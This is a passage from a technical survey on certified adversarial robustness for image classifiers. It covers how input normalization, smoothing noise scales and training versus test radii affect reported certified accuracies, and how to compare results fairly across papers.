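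Certified accuracy is 20 points lower with normalization. The drop can't all be attributed to normalization, because the two networks also had different training objectives. But accuracy under attack is only 3 points lower, so most of the loss is in what can be certified. Trockman and Kolter also searched for the steepest changes near the test images. The steepest they found averaged 0.74 without normalization, where the bound is 1, and 2.25 with it, where the bound is 4.1. The larger bound is therefore probably also looser.

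The other layer types in the comparison lost between 19 and 23 points. OSSN, a layer that divides a convolution by an estimate of its largest stretch, ranked last of the five types without normalization and third with it.

These results also suggest that comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack can reveal a missing normalization factor. If the evaluation had treated the normalized Cayley network as having L = 1, its nominal radius of 36/255 would have been only 8.8/255 in pixel space. Linear interpolation between the natural accuracy and the certified accuracy at 36/255 gives a certified accuracy of roughly 70% at that smaller radius. This is higher than the 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 36/255, which would be impossible if the certificate were valid at 36/255. The check works only if the attack runs in pixel space. An attack that applies 36/255 to normalized inputs would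 omit the same factor, and the two accuracies would look consistent.

### Why rescaling need not cost anything

Dividing all channels by the same number doesn't by itself make a network harder to certify. If g is a 1-Lipschitz function of the normalized input, s·g(x/s) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the pixels. Its Lipschitz constant and margins are both s times those of g(x/s), so every certified radius is the same. Networks built from orthogonal layers and MaxMin activations, which sort pairs of values, can represent this rescaled function by scaling their biases. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) similarly argues that an encoder with a larger Lipschitz constant gives no better certificate, because it is equivalent to multiplying the input by that constant and using an orthogonal encoder.

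Normalization does change how the training loss treats the margins. Trockman and Kolter use a hinge loss, which penalizes an image until its margin reaches a target of √2·L·0.5. For L = 1 the target is 0.71, equivalent to a pixel radius of 0.5. If code normalizes the inputs but leaves the target at 0.71, the loss stops penalizing an image at a pixel radius of only 31/255, which is below the test radius of 36/255. Using the full Lipschitz constant, including normalization, in the target avoids this.

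Some methods divide the logits by a constant temperature τ before computing the loss, which has the same kind of effect. *LiST* (2026), a training method for Lipschitz networks, treats this division as scaling L by 1/τ and includes it in the Lipschitz constant instead of tuning it separately. An L other than 1 in a recent paper may therefore come from a choice about the loss rather than from normalization. If the inputs are also normalized, the certificate must include both factors.

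Subtracting the mean centres the inputs without changing the certified radius. Trockman and Kolter got their best certified accuracy without normalizing, as had earlier work on BCOP, a competing orthogonal layer. They also report higher accuracy with normalized inputs in their tests against attacks, but for the architecture in the table above, only natural accuracy was higher with normalization.

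### What other Lipschitz papers state

Most other papers describe the certificate more clearly than the input scale. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, count an image as certified if margin/√2 is at least 36/255, which assumes a Lipschitz constant L of 1. They build each layer from the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one that equals minus its own transpose), and this exponential is always orthogonal. They cut the infinite series off after 12 terms, with an error of at most 0.0000024 per layer. Even over 40 layers this changes the radius by only about 0.01%, so a constant of 1 is accurate for the layers. The main text doesn't mention input normalization, though this omission isn't evidence of an error. The certificate holds at 36/255 in pixel space if the inputs are unnormalized or only centred, but the radius would need to be rescaled if they are divided by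 a standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues describe GloRo networks, from Leino and colleagues, as computing the Lipschitz constant of every layer during the forward pass, rather than fixing it at 1, and building the certificate into the training loss. The certificate uses the product of these constants. If normalization is one of the layers, its factor enters the product automatically, and training can compensate by shrinking other layers' constants. If the data loader normalizes the images first, the product omits that factor. LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet use this method, at least for their convolutions. Hu and colleagues don't state how they scale the inputs, and they list GloRo, Cayley and skew orthogonal networks side by side at 36/255 in their main table without discussing scaling.

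Newer designs keep the same formula. Lai and colleagues define L by comparing changes in the network's output with changes in its input. Whether this gives a radius in pixel units depends on whether that input is taken before or after normalization.

Hu and colleagues found the one confirmed error in this literature, which is unrelated to normalization. The public code for SLL, one of the designs they compared, produced layers that were not Lipschitz in the way the certificate requires. They contacted the SLL team, devised a fix and used it when they tested SLL layers inside their own network. In their note, they don't say how much the flaw affects the SLL scores published earlier. The error shows that a correct theorem isn't enough, because the constant in the formula has to describe the code that ran.

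### Noise before normalization in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, normalizing the input after adding the noise does not change the formula for the certified radius. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, and any step after the noise, including normalization or clipping, counts as part of that classifier. The radius is in the same units as the noise level σ, so noise added to pixel values gives a radius in pixel units.

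If code normalizes first and then adds noise, both the noise and the radius are in normalized units. For example, if σ = 0.25 and the base classifier picks the right class on 90% of an image's noisy copies, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, ignoring sampling error. This is a pixel radius of 82/255 if the noise was added to the pixels, but only 0.32 × 0.1994 = 0.064, or 16/255, if it was added to inputs normalized with the smaller set of CIFAR-10 standard deviations.

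The mistake would also make the classifier look unusually accurate, because the true noise is weaker than the stated noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report a natural accuracy of 67% for their model with σ = 0.25 and 44% for the one with σ = 1.0. Noise of 1.0 on normalized ImageNet inputs is only about 0.22 to 0.23 in pixel space, so a classifier trained this way should behave much like their 0.25 model, which certifies 49% of images at a pixel radius of 0.5. A normalized radius of 2.0 guarantees a pixel radius of 0.45, so an author who forgot to convert could report about 49% certified accuracy at "2.0", compared with 19% for the best model of Cohen and colleagues at a pixel radius of 2.0.

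Two changes can repair the reversed order. One is to multiply every certified radius by s_min. This applies the rule in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, which adds noise after an encoder with Lipschitz constant L and divides the resulting radius by L. For normalization, L is 1/s_min. The other is to give each channel its own noise level of σ/s_c in normalized space. This is equivalent to adding noise of level σ to the pixels, so it keeps the full pixel radius.

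Cohen and colleagues did use the reversed order in one set of experiments, and said so. They compared smoothing with released networks that expected preprocessed data, so they preprocessed the data first and reported radii on each network's own scale. The three kinds of preprocessing they describe affect the radius differently:

- For the ℓ2 networks of Wong and colleagues, they subtracted a mean from each channel and divided all three by 0.225.
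- For a CIFAR-10 network from Zhang and colleagues (2018), they subtracted 0.5 from every pixel.
- For a network from Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018), trained on photographs of house numbers, they only scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1.

Only the networks of Wong and colleagues need a conversion. Their training radii are 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplying these by 0.225 gives 9/255, 36/255 and 144/255, which confirms that the standard 36/255 is a pixel-space radius. A reader who took 0.628 as a pixel-space radius would think the network was trained for 160/255. The smoothed classifiers in this comparison used σ = 0.6, which is 0.135 in pixel space, so the noise is much weaker than it looks next to the 0.25 in the main experiments.

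Cohen and colleagues warn that the radii in their comparison with Zhang and colleagues are not comparable with those elsewhere in their paper, because of the preprocessing. But the only preprocessing step they describe is subtracting 0.5, which doesn't change any distance. Either the warning is unnecessary or they left out a step.

### Inputs from −1 to 1

Many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, work on pixel values between −1 and 1. This range matters for smoothing because a diffusion model can also remove noise from the noisy copies before they are classified. Carlini and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model this way in their method, DDS, which gave the best smoothing results at radii of 0.25 and 0.5 in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

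Mapping a pixel value x to 2x − 1 normalizes it with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This doubles every distance, so pixel noise of level σ becomes noise of level 2σ, and halving a radius computed on the normalized scale gives the pixel radius. The conversion is exact because all channels share the same factor.

The factor of two also determines which denoising step to use. At each step, a typical diffusion model expects an input of the form

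√a · z + √(1 − a) · noise,

where z is the clean image on the −1 to 1 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Dividing by √a shows that the noise level relative to the image is √((1 − a)/a). Setting this equal to 2σ gives

a = 1/(1 + 4σ²).

For σ = 0.25, the correct step has a = 0.8. Without the factor of two, the formula would give a = 0.94, which corresponds to a step with half as much noise.

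Forgetting the factor at this point makes the method look worse, because the denoiser leaves some of the noise in and the classifier makes more mistakes. The certificate is still valid, since the denoiser is part of the base classifier. Forgetting to halve the radius is more serious, because an author who computed the DDS radii on the −1 to 1 scale and reported them unchanged would claim 79.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 instead of 65.5%.

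## Training at one radius and testing at another

The radius reported with a certified accuracy is the radius used in testing. Researchers often train the network at a larger radius, up to twice the test radius on MNIST, and some methods use a third radius for the attacks they run during training. The certificate is still valid, but comparisons between methods can be unfair because a higher score may come from the training radius rather than the method.

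### Three radii in one experiment

Training and testing a network with MTL-IBP involves three radii:

- The test radius sets the ball over which the verifier has to prove the prediction correct.
- The training radius sets the input box for the IBP loss.
- The attack radius limits how far from the original image PGD may search for an adversarial example during training.

With α as the weight on the IBP part, the training loss is

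L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP.

When all three radii are equal, L_attack can't exceed the true worst-case loss in the test ball and L_IBP can't fall below it, so increasing α moves the mixture from an underestimate towards an overestimate. If the attack radius is larger than the test radius, PGD can find images outside the test ball, so L_attack may also exceed the true worst-case loss.

Certified training starts at a radius near zero and raises it over a ramp-up phase, so "training radius" normally means the final value. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the ramp-up on MNIST takes 20 of the 70 epochs (passes through the training images).

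A paper may use the same symbol for both the training radius and the test radius. Shi and colleagues use ε_target in their main text for the radius that training ramps up to, but in an appendix they use it for the test radius and write ε_train for the training radius. A reader who assumes the first meaning throughout would misread the appendix's table of MNIST results.

### Why the certificate stays valid

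A verifier takes the trained weights, an image and the test radius as input, and its proof does not depend on how the weights were trained. Training at a radius also does not by itself guarantee that a network can be certified at that radius, as the near-zero certified accuracy of PGD-trained networks shows.

One network can therefore have valid certificates at several test radii. Gowal and colleagues trained an IBP network on MNIST at 0.4 and tested it at 0.2, obtaining a certified accuracy of 95.52%. In figures collected by Shi and colleagues, what appears to be the same network has a certified accuracy of 84.99% at 0.4 with plain IBP bounds. The natural accuracy is 98.34% in both cases, since the test radius does not affect unperturbed images.

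If the evaluation code mistakenly keeps a larger training radius for the test, the reported score is too low but still valid. If it instead verifies only the small box that SABR uses in training, the score is too high and the certificate is unsound, because the box doesn't cover the test ball.

A mismatch between training and test radii can also complicate a ranking. In the comparison at 0.2, Gowal and colleagues trained their IBP network at twice the test radius, while the network that used the method of Wong and colleagues was trained at 0.2. Both certificates are valid, but the difference between them reflects the training radius as well as the method.

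### What published methods use

On MNIST, Shi and colleagues trained at 0.2 for a test radius of 0.1 and at 0.4 for a test radius of 0.3. They followed the original CROWN-IBP paper by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and said the aim was to reduce overfitting, which means doing better on the training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the training radius in the IBP and CROWN-IBP papers was reportedly 1.1 times the test radius, so 2.2/255 for 2/255 and 8.8/255 for 8/255.

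Mao and colleagues trained every method at a radius of 0.2 when testing at 0.1 on MNIST, including the two methods that train only on attacks. They trained every method at the test radius for 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. They tuned the training radius only for the test radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, choosing between 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times that value. SABR and STAPS did best at 3/255, the largest of these. IBP, CROWN-IBP, MTL-IBP and TAPS, a relative of STAPS that uses the full input box, did best at 2/255.

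#### SABR's small boxes

SABR computes its IBP loss on a box whose half-width is a fixed fraction of the training radius. This fraction can be misleading when the training and test radii differ, as this benchmark's settings show.

| Benchmark | Training radius | Fraction | Half-width of the box | Half-width as a share of the test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 80% |
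| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3/255 | 0.1 | 0.3/255 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 70% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 | 40% |

The two MNIST boxes are equally large relative to the test radius, although one fraction is half the other.

At a test radius of 2/255, the box can even lie completely outside the test ball. A box of half-width 0.3/255 fits inside the training ball if its centre is up to 2.7/255 from the original image. If the attack pushes a colour value that far, the box covers changes of 2.4/255 to 3/255 in that value, while the test allows at most 2/255. Training on such a box can still help inside the test ball, but the training loss does not estimate the loss at the test radius.

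At this radius SABR also multiplies the interval widths by 0.8 at every ReLU. The network has six ReLU layers, so the shrinking alone would reduce an interval to about a quarter of its width, which further weakens the pressure on the weights.

#### MTL-IBP's larger attacks

In the CIFAR-10 setting with radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues doubled MTL-IBP's attack radius to 4/255 and left its training radius at 2/255. They followed De Palma and colleagues, who had enlarged the attack in this setting. No other method or setting in the benchmark has an enlarged attack.

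The larger attack radius gives finer control over the mixture of attack loss and IBP loss. It raises the attack loss and so gives it more emphasis in training. Kaulen and colleagues compare this to SABR's shrinking at each ReLU, which also shifts emphasis away from the IBP bounds. A larger attack radius can therefore counteract a larger training radius, which strengthens the IBP loss.

### Why a larger training radius can help

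The simplest reason to train at a larger radius than the one tested is to leave a safety margin. In the two-pixel classifier, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can lower the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 by at most 7ε. Suppose training gives a class A image a margin of 0.7, just enough for a radius of 0.1. A similar test image might have a margin of only 0.6, which makes it robust up to a radius of about 0.086 but not at 0.1.

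Training at 0.12 instead requires a margin of 0.84 on the training image. Changing the classifier's constant from −2.8 to −2.66 can achieve this, and it also raises the test image's margin to 0.74. The test image is now robust up to 0.106 and passes at 0.1.

The same change can lower natural accuracy. An image of class B with a score of −0.1 now has a score of 0.04, so the classifier misclassifies it. This image was too close to the boundary to be certified at 0.1 even before the change. In this example, training at the larger radius adds one certified image and loses one correct prediction.

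A larger training radius also acts as regularization, because IBP training restricts the weights more when the input box is wider. This usually makes the bounds tighter at the test radius too. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained at larger radii had much higher propagation tightness, which measures how close IBP's bounds are to the best possible ones.

Tighter bounds may not help, though, since the networks with looser bounds certify more images at 2/255. Plain IBP already restricts the weights heavily at that radius, which may be why it gained nothing from training at 2.5/255 or 3/255. SABR applies IBP to a much smaller box, so it restricts the weights less and leaves more room to increase the training radius.

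Training at a larger radius could also help by reducing the number of switching ReLUs, which a branch-and-bound verifier has to split into cases. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of switching ReLUs from 50 noisy copies of each input, testing MNIST networks built for radii of 0.1 and 0.3 at both radii. A larger training radius did not always reduce the share. If these were the benchmark's tuned networks, the ones built for 0.1 were trained at 0.2, so the training radii were closer together than 0.1 and 0.3.

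Other forms of regularization can have some of the same effect. Mao and colleagues saw strong overfitting with the settings in earlier papers and countered it with an ℓ1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. For IBP, a small penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99% at 2/255, but the same penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255. More regularization of any kind may therefore lower certified accuracy at 8/255, unless something else in the training loss offsets it.

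### A case where the smaller training radius looks better

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of training radii is a pair of IBP results on MNIST, both certified at 0.3. Shi and colleagues trained at 0.4 and reached 93.10% certified accuracy and 97.67% natural accuracy. Mao and colleagues retuned IBP, trained at 0.3, and reached 93.80% certified accuracy and 98.54% natural accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also ran the earlier settings in their own code and got 93.18%, so the new code alone accounts for little of the gain. Their IBP network without an ℓ1 penalty certifies 93.56%, which is 0.38 points higher. If the run with the earlier settings trained at 0.4, as Shi and colleagues did, much of this difference may come from the smaller training radius of the network without the penalty. The difference is about four times the standard deviation across seeds for IBP in this setting, but each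 figure comes from a single run and other settings may also have changed.

The 0.87-point difference in natural accuracy doesn't depend on the verifier, and it also matters for comparisons with newer methods. MTL-IBP led IBP by 1.13 points of natural accuracy on this benchmark in the published results, but by only 0.20 points after retuning. Part of the original lead was probably due to training IBP at a radius of 0.4, which reduced its natural accuracy.

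### A joint search over training settings

Kaulen and colleagues included the training radius in a much larger search. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255, all with the same seven-layer network. In additional experiments, they used MNIST at 0.3, two relatives of MTL-IBP and several other network sizes.

For each method and benchmark, the search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100 trials, with one combination of settings per trial. The training radius was the test radius multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the search also enlarged the attack radius by a separate factor between 1 and 3. The search also covered the learning rate, the optimizer, the length of the warm-up and ramp-up phases, the regularization and each method's own trade-off setting.

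Each run started with ten random combinations. A statistical model then predicted natural and certified accuracy for untried combinations, and the search picked those most likely to improve the trade-off. The goal was to find a Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. The search excluded networks below a minimum on either accuracy, for example 60% natural and 40% certified at 2/255.

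Verifying 300 networks with branch and bound would have taken too long, so during the search Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, a tighter method that uses linear bounds throughout the network. They then ran the strong verifier αβ-CROWN on networks from the resulting front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

This shortcut could affect the choice of training radius. Low-compute verifiers favour networks with tight bounds, and a larger training radius tends to tighten those bounds. At 8/255, low-compute and full verification ranked MTL-IBP networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, based on ten networks. A search using full verification might have selected different training radii at 2/255.

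The range of the training factor starts at 1, so the search could not show whether a training radius below the test radius would work better. On MNIST with a test radius of 0.3, any factor of 1.67 or more gives a training radius of at least 0.5, which is large enough that every ball contains the same grey image.

#### Where the factors mattered

Kaulen and colleagues used a method called fANOVA to estimate each setting's importance, measured as its share of the variation in predicted accuracy.

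- For IBP, the training factor was highly influential at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, where they report that larger values gave higher certified accuracy.
- For SABR, a training factor above 1 influenced the trade-off on all three main benchmarks. The size of the small box mattered greatly everywhere, and so did the attack settings, including the attack factor.
- For MTL-IBP, the weight α was very important in every setting. The training and attack factors also played a key role on many benchmarks.
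- For CROWN-IBP, their account stresses the weights that shift the loss between clean images, linear bounds and IBP bounds, and doesn't single out the training factor.

High importance means accuracy varied a lot with the setting across the range searched. Readers can't infer from it whether raising the factor improves a well-tuned network, or by how much.

#### The values found

Kaulen and colleagues list up to three networks from each front. For the two methods that use attacks, the table shows the listed network with the highest certified accuracy.

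| Benchmark | Method | Training factor | Training radius | Attack factor | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1.527 | 3.05/255 | 2.934 | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.168 | 2.34/255 | 2.274 | 79.10% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1 | 8/255 | 1.345 | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.102 | 8.82/255 | 1 | 51.87% | 35.74% |
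| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1.777 | 1.78/255 | 2.721 | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.295 | 1.30/255 | 2.282 | 39.75% | 30.67% |

At the small test radii, both methods use larger training radii and much larger attacks. At 8/255, both factors of increase are close to 1. Mao and colleagues chose 3/255 from only three options, but SABR's training radius for testing at 2/255 is almost the same, which makes their value more credible.

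The attack factor probably multiplies the training radius, since the attack and the bounds follow the same ramp-up. In that case, the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 was trained with attacks of up to 5.3/255. If the factor multiplies the test radius instead, the largest attack radius is 4.5/255. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by giving the attack radius itself in brightness steps.

SABR's boxes became very small. On TinyImageNet, the network in the table uses a fraction of 0.002, so its box has a half-width below 0.004 brightness steps. This is close to plain adversarial training with a small amount of IBP added, yet a verifier can certify 28.86% of the images.

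For plain IBP, the training factor can be interpreted only together with the weight κ. The loss is κ times the loss on clean images plus (1 − κ) times the IBP loss. The next table shows the two ends of each IBP front, with the final value of κ.

| Benchmark | End of the front | Training factor | Final κ | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | highest natural | 1.248 | 0.89 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
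| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | highest certified | 1 | 0.18 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | highest natural | 1.008 | 0.72 | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | highest certified | 1.467 | 0.46 | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | highest natural | 1.403 | 0.93 | 34.24% | 20.79% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | highest certified | 1.027 | 0.87 | 31.92% | 21.82% |

At 8/255, the network with the higher certified accuracy has the larger factor, as expected, but in the other two settings the network with the higher natural accuracy does. The TinyImageNet result contradicts the general pattern that Kaulen and colleagues report, though two networks are too few to disprove it.

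The larger training radius likely compensates for the small weight on the IBP loss. When 93% of the weight is on clean images, only 7% is on the IBP loss, and a larger box makes the IBP loss stronger. A large training radius with a small weight can therefore restrict the network less than a small radius with a large weight. Anyone who copies a training factor from one of these networks without its κ will probably get a different trade-off.

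### How much of the gain comes from the radius

The retuned networks are often much better than those of Mao and colleagues. The table compares the two studies, using the networks Kaulen and colleagues selected for this purpose. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier benchmark | After the joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
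| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
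| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

These gains come from joint tuning, so they can't be attributed to the training radius alone. Neither study reports runs in which only that radius changes. The two columns also differ in many other settings, including the optimizer, the batch size and the weight on clean images. Both studies tuned on the test set, which inflates both columns.

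Some of the improvement does not come from the training radius. On TinyImageNet, the retuned IBP network in the table has a training factor of 1, as in the earlier benchmark, yet it gains 5.4 points of natural accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy. Part of that gain may come from the architecture, because Mao and colleagues doubled the stride of the last convolution on TinyImageNet to save computation.

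In another case, CROWN-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy rises from 57.11% to 60.94%. Another network on the same front also has a certified accuracy of 57.11%, but its natural accuracy is 77.69%, ten points above that of the earlier CROWN-IBP network. Its training factor is 1.009, so a larger training radius can't explain the ten-point difference.

A change in the method may explain more. Mao and colleagues used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the final loss directly instead of bounding the margin against each class. Kaulen and colleagues turned it off on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. Shi and colleagues had found that, at 2/255, a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bounds until the end of training certified 56.39% without loss fusion and 39.56% with it.

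The training radius is a more plausible cause of the gain for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, where certified accuracy rises from 27.73% to 30.67%. Kaulen and colleagues name the scaled radii and a smaller α as the most important differences from earlier settings. They raised the training factor from 1, the value Mao and colleagues used, to 1.295. They also raised the attack factor from 1 to 2.282 and lowered α from 0.05 to 0.001. All three changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

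SABR has the largest gain in the table, 6.5 points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. Its training factor rose to 1.267, but the fraction that sets the size of its box also fell from 0.4 to 0.001. This 400-fold reduction seems the more likely cause of the gain.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested how well MTL-IBP performs when only α, the trade-off setting, is tuned. They took the CIFAR-10 settings of De Palma and colleagues, tried 20 values of α and compared the results using CROWN. The joint search produced competitive networks at both radii and sometimes better ones at 2/255. So tuning the radii and everything else can help, but tuning α alone from good initial settings already works well.

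A direct test would be to train networks with IBP at 8/255 using factors of 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, with three seeds each and no other changes. Training and certifying all 15 networks would take only about 125 hours on a single graphics card, based on the times that Mao and colleagues report for IBP. Repeating the test with a few values of κ would show how much of the effect remains once the weight on clean images can be adjusted.

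### Two fair designs

One way to compare methods fairly is to train them all at the same radius. This takes little compute, is easy to describe, and prevents a new method from gaining an advantage through a setting its competitors never had. Mao and colleagues do this in their benchmark, except at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

The weakness of a shared training radius is that it affects methods differently. IBP uses the whole training box, SABR uses a small part of it, and MTL-IBP may give the whole box a weight of only 0.01. For tests at 2/255, training at 2/255 would suit IBP and hold SABR back, while training at 3/255 would do the reverse. The choice of shared radius can therefore influence how the methods rank.

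The alternative is to give each method the same budget for finding its own settings, including the training radius, as Kaulen and colleagues did. This shows which method gives the best network for a given amount of effort, which is the more practical question.

But equal tuning budgets are hard to define. The search had 12 settings to tune for IBP and 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP, so the same number of trials covers the options for those two less thoroughly. Trials also take longer for some methods. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the 300 trials took 96 hours for IBP, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. In equal hours, IBP could have run about three times as many trials as CROWN-IBP.

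A large search can also select settings that did well by chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained each combination once during the search, so a favourable seed could put a network on the front. When they retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some were no longer on the front. For this reason, they treat differences of up to half a point from earlier results as insignificant.

Equal tuning budgets seem the stronger design for showing that one method is better than another, with settings chosen on separate validation images and the final networks retrained with several seeds. A shared training radius is more useful for explaining a gain. If a new method trains at 3/255 and its baseline at 2/255, two extra runs with the radii swapped would show whether the advantage depends on that choice. An author who tunes the training radius for the new method and copies the baseline's score from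 an older paper has matched neither the tuning budgets nor the training radii, so a lead of a point or less is weak evidence that the new method is better.

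## Comparing results from different papers

Certified accuracies from different papers belong in one table only if they come from the same test. Most papers leave out at least one detail needed to check this. Whoever compiles the table has to work out what each number measures, convert what can be converted, and mark or leave out the rest. Mao and colleagues note that papers on certified training often quote earlier scores, even when the verifiers and time limits differ, because rerunning the methods takes a lot of computation.

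### Deciding whether a number can go in

Papers can use the same column heading for certified and adversarial results. In the tables of Wong and colleagues, "robust error" is 100% minus the certified accuracy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use the same term for the error under AutoAttack, even for networks with certified training. Subtracting that error from 100% gives an adversarial accuracy, and treating it as a certified accuracy would overstate how robust these networks have been proved to be.

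The radius can also change within a paper. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 for the CIFAR-10 results in their opening chart, but 2/255 in their main comparison. The chart also shows only the best of several certified training methods.

For a number that really is a certified accuracy, the following rules cover most cases.

| Detail | If it differs from the rest of the table | If neither paper nor code settles it |
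|---|---|---|
| Norm | Use a separate table, or convert by containment and enter a lower bound | Leave the number out |
| Test radius | Enter a result at a larger radius as a lower bound; leave out a result at a smaller one | Leave the number out |
| Pixel scale | Convert the radius to pixel space, then apply the rule for test radius | Leave the number out, or mark it if pixel space is very likely |
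| Clipping | Enter an unclipped result among clipped ones; mark a clipped result among unclipped ones | Mark it |
| Training radius | Enter the number and give the training radius | Mark it |
| Number of models | Give each model its own row | Mark it |
| Verifier | Enter the number and give the verifier and time limit | Mark it |

The norm, test radius and pixel scale get the strictest treatment because a mistake in any of them changes which perturbations the certificate covers.

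The original smoothing method certifies 61.0% of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Because that radius is larger than 36/255, the result is a lower bound at 36/255 and can go in a 36/255 column as "at least 61.0%". A score at 36/255 doesn't show how many images would still pass at 0.25, so it can't go in a 0.25 column.

It is safer to take the numbers for such tables from the papers that first reported them than from surveys, which can miss better results. Mao and colleagues point out that the 2023 benchmark by Li, Xie and Li gives best certified accuracies of 89% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, although newer methods have passed 93% and 62%. Both figures are also below results from 2018, when Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% on MNIST and Wong and colleagues certified 53.9% on CIFAR-10 with a single network.

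### One model or the best of several

A row of certified accuracies at increasing radii can describe one model or the best of several models at each radius. Cohen and colleagues summarize their ImageNet results the second way, choosing the best noise level for each ℓ2 radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best noise level σ | Certified | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
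| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Every row of the table gives the noise level and natural accuracy, so a careful reader can see that the model changes. If somebody copies only the certified column, the sequence 49%, 37%, 19%, 12% looks like the results of a single classifier that weakens gradually. A reader may then pair it with the 67% natural accuracy from the top row, although no classifier in the table has that combination.

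The σ = 0.25 model certifies no inputs at a radius of 1.0, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies is about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for this model.

The same limit suggests a misprint in the row for radius 2.0. For σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.9, so a model with that noise level can't certify any image at 2.0 without a larger sample, about 218,000 noisy copies per image, all classified the same way. Unless this row used such a sample, the 19% probably belongs to the σ = 1.0 model, whose natural accuracy is 44% rather than 57%.

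On that reading, the published figures limit each model's certified accuracy. The ranges below follow because certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, and can't exceed natural accuracy or the best figure that Cohen and colleagues report at each radius.

| Noise level σ | Natural | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37–49% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
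| 1.0 | 44% | 19–44% | 19–37% | 19% | 12% |

Anyone who deploys a smoothed classifier has to choose one of these rows before knowing how large an attack will be.

Tables for Lipschitz networks usually give one network per row, with every certified accuracy computed from the same margins. Comparing such a row with a smoothing row that reports the best of several models at each radius gives smoothing an advantage at every radius where the model was switched. Giving each smoothed model its own row removes this advantage. Choosing the best Lipschitz network separately at each radius also removes it, but the resulting row no longer describes a single network that a user could deploy.

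The advantage of reporting a different network for each test radius varies in size. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, takes MNIST networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 and also tests them at several smaller radii. Its best verified errors are 7.02% at a test radius of 0.3 and 12.06% at 0.4, from two different networks. But the network with 12.06% at 0.4 has an error of 7.03% at 0.3, so using it for both radii adds only one error per 10,000 images.

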